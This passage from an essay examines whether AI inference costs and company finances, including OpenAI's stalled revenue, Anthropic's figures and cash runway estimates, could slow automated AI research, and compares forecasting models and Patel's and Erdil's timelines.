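Customers would benefit less if chips became more expensive at the same time, a possibility Patel raises in *why compute might get 10x more expensive*. If a task needs a tenth as many chips but each chip rents for three times as much, the task costs 30% of what it did before instead of 10%. If chips rent for ten times as much, the cost doesn't change. AI companies would cause some of this increase themselves, because better AI researchers make every chip more valuable to them. A company with chips on long contracts would still benefit, but a call centre that buys tokens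 at the market price might not. Automated research could then speed up while ordinary automation stayed expensive.

### What if customers can't pay for the chips?

The money for AI research has to come from customers or investors. If AI costs too much for most customers, an AI company's revenue may stop growing, its investors may lose patience, and it may be unable to buy chips for its AI researchers. High AI prices in the wider economy would then slow AI research too, although the high-value reply treats AI research as separate from the wider economy.

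Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*, reports that OpenAI's annualised revenue (recent sales scaled up to a full year) was about $50 billion at the end of November. That was roughly the same as two months earlier and about 20% below the company's plan.

OpenAI also had an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion in the third quarter on revenue of $10 billion, according to Dina (2026) in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*. Its costs were therefore about $20.9 billion. Revenue covered 48% of them, up from 40% in the second quarter, and investors' money covered the rest.

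The stall doesn't seem to be mainly because customers can't afford AI. The reports attribute it partly to GPT-6.2's poor reception, and rival models are taking customers. But price still matters to buyers. The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) attributes the growth before the stall to aggressive price cuts as well as better models and agents. *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026) reports that customers have not increased their spending since then.

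Anthropic is in a much stronger position, as the third-quarter figures in the table show. The comparison is rough because Anthropic counts all its sales through cloud companies, while OpenAI counts only its share of some such sales.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $10 billion | $17 billion |
| Growth since the second quarter | Almost 50% | 47% |
| Adjusted operating margin | −109% | 15% |
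| Adjusted costs covered by revenue | 48% | 118% |

Most of Anthropic's revenue comes from businesses. PitchBook (2026) put their share at 80% in June. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) reports that 11,900 business customers were each worth more than $100,000 a year to Anthropic, up from 950 in September 2025.

Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money* describes Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, as the company's biggest driver of growth, with annualised revenue above $2.5 billion in February. Anthropic's revenue was about $4.7 billion in the first quarter, or $19 billion a year, so Claude Code brought in around 13% of the total. Coding's total share must be higher, because other companies' coding tools also run on Claude.

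Anthropic can therefore pay for a lot of research without selling much to households or to employers of low-paid workers. The risk is that its business customers will cut back, as Uber and Apple did by setting spending limits.

### How long would the money last?

Forlini reports that OpenAI expects to use up $45 billion in cash this year and has $130 billion on its balance sheet. The table shows how much money OpenAI would need by the end of March 2028, its target date, if its costs grew from their third-quarter level at different rates. It assumes that OpenAI's revenue stays at $50 billion a year, that it raises no more money, and that it can spend all $130 billion. The last column also assumes that its computing power grows as fast as its costs and that efficiency improves 2.5-fold a year.

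| Growth in OpenAI's costs | Money needed by March 2028 | Time until it can run ten times as many AI researchers |
|---|---|---|
| None | $45 billion | 30 months |
| Doubling every year | $117 billion | 17 months |
| Tripling every year | $187 billion | 14 months |

OpenAI could afford to double its spending every year until its target date even if its revenue never grew again, though it would have little money left by then. To keep tripling its spending, it would have to raise about $57 billion more. By this estimate, flat revenue would only slightly slow the growth in its AI researchers before 2028. The delay would be much longer if investors insisted that OpenAI stop increasing its costs, or if revenue fell.

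Investors have already become more cautious about OpenAI. It is struggling to complete a $20 billion funding round, even after reducing the amount and the valuation it sought. On the day news of its flat revenue broke, shares in CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, fell 12%. Nvidia's fell 8%, though a difficult Senate hearing for its chief executive also contributed.

Investors were far more willing to fund Anthropic, which raised $81 billion when it went public in November, as Landymore reports. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) reads the company's prospectus as a plan to "close the loop", that is, to have AI improve AI. Anthropic warns in the prospectus that it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve this. Investors who accept that plan are funding automated research directly, before ordinary customers can afford its results.

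Even so, Anthropic needs its revenue to keep growing. About $69.8 billion of its commitments are due in the 12 months from October 2026, slightly more than a year's revenue at the third-quarter rate ($67.8 billion). Its reserves, which Mowshowitz puts at $131 billion before the public offering, could cover a shortfall for a while. But Anthropic expects nearly half of its $895.4 billion in commitments to come due before the end of 2030, or around $100 billion a year. Tully notes that it can't cancel most of its main computing contracts, so it would owe the money even if customers stopped buying.

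Anthropic has already given up profit for computing power. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, reports that $5 billion of short-term computing costs took the company from a $974 million profit in the second quarter to a loss in the third. At the same revenue, it would have made an operating profit of about $4.4 billion without that spending.

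Trouble at one AI company needn't slow the others. Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis told the Dwarkesh Podcast that about a third of the computing power coming online this year is for OpenAI and Anthropic. If OpenAI had to give up some of its share, Anthropic or Google could rent it, perhaps at a lower price. AI research overall would slow mainly if investors lost confidence in the whole industry.

### How forecasting models treat the cost of running AI

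Davidson's 2023 report sets aside the hourly price of AI in its main argument, but its underlying model gives every task a compute requirement for running AI as well as for training it. In the model, a company can also use a smaller training run if it uses more compute to run the resulting AI, which is an early version of the trade-off that Ord later emphasised. Once AI has automated a small share of tasks, investors in the model see its potential and quickly increase their spending, before most of the economy has changed.

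*GATE: An Integrated Assessment Model for AI Automation* (2025), by Erdil, Besiroglu and colleagues at Epoch AI, gives running costs a larger role. In the model, larger training runs and better algorithms increase the share of tasks that AI can do, but the economy must divide its remaining compute among those tasks. Expensive inference therefore holds back output even after AI can do the work. The payer is an imaginary planner who looks ahead and decides how much the whole economy should invest. The model doesn't include employers who compare the cost of an AI with a wage, or companies that have to persuade investors after a bad quarter.

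The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, limits how much compute AI can use to reach the first milestone in its December 2025 model. To count as an "automated coder", an AI must be able to replace all of an AI company's programmers while using only 5% of the company's compute. A company with OpenAI's 2026 compute budget of about $50 billion could therefore spend $2.5 billion a year on replacing them. If it had 3,000 programmers, that would be about $830,000 for each one, around three and a half times what an ordinary engineer costs. An AI company can therefore reach the milestone with AI that would be far too expensive for most other employers.

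The group extrapolates METR's time horizons to predict when AI will be good enough. METR measures these horizons with generous budgets, so the prediction would be too early if the AI that reached the required horizon needed much more than 5% of the company's compute. With cost ratios near 3%, this is not yet a problem. The 2025 model put full automation of coding about three years later than the group's previous model did. The main reason was a smaller expected speedup from partly automated research, not the price of inference.

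Weak sales don't reduce a particular company's research budget in any of these models. Davidson and the AI Futures Project choose in advance how spending or computing power will grow, and the planner in GATE always has willing investors. Anyone who expects customers' budgets to slow AI research has to enter slower growth by hand.

### Patel's 2030 and Erdil's 2040

In his November 2026 essay *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. The first date is close to OpenAI's target of March 2028. Earlier in 2026, he would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. On an earlier episode of the Limitless Podcast, he gave a 60% chance of artificial general intelligence, roughly AI as capable as people in every area, by 2040.

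AI's rapid progress in mathematics was a major reason for the change. According to TBPN Digest's *Dwarkesh Patel on AI acceleration, the missing ChatGPT moment for agents* (2025), Patel had been more cautious in March 2025 because he thought AI's usefulness, not its cost, was limiting its economic impact. Tokens were already very cheap, but agents were unreliable and call centres were still fully staffed.

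Ege Erdil expects a slower transition. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a discussion Patel published on 27 November, Erdil gave about a 20% chance that, before 2029, AI research would accelerate itself enough to produce AI better than any human expert. His median estimate for full automation was 2040.

Erdil's published reasons mostly concern how much else has to change. In Metacast's 2025 interview *AGI is Still 30 Years Away*, he and Besiroglu compare AI with the industrial revolution, which needed changes in farming, transport, law, finance and cities as well as more horsepower. Very capable AI would likewise be one part of a larger transition. Cheap inference could be another part, but their comparison doesn't depend on it.

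The ten-year gap between 2030 and 2040 overstates the disagreement, because the two dates are for different events. A system could match Patel's experts even if it cost $1,000 an hour, while full automation requires AI cheap enough to replace ordinary workers, enough chips to run it, and machines for physical work.

Price alone would probably not account for the whole gap between Patel's date and Erdil's. Suppose Patel is right about 2030, but the first AI to match experts is a hundred times too expensive for ordinary jobs. If efficiency improves 2.5-fold a year, the price will be low enough in 2035, or a year or more earlier if AI researchers help to reduce it. At 1.5-fold a year, the slowest estimate Tadepalli considers, it would take until 2041. Inference costs alone could therefore delay Patel's date to Erdil's only if the first expert-level AI is extremely expensive and its price then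 falls unusually slowly.
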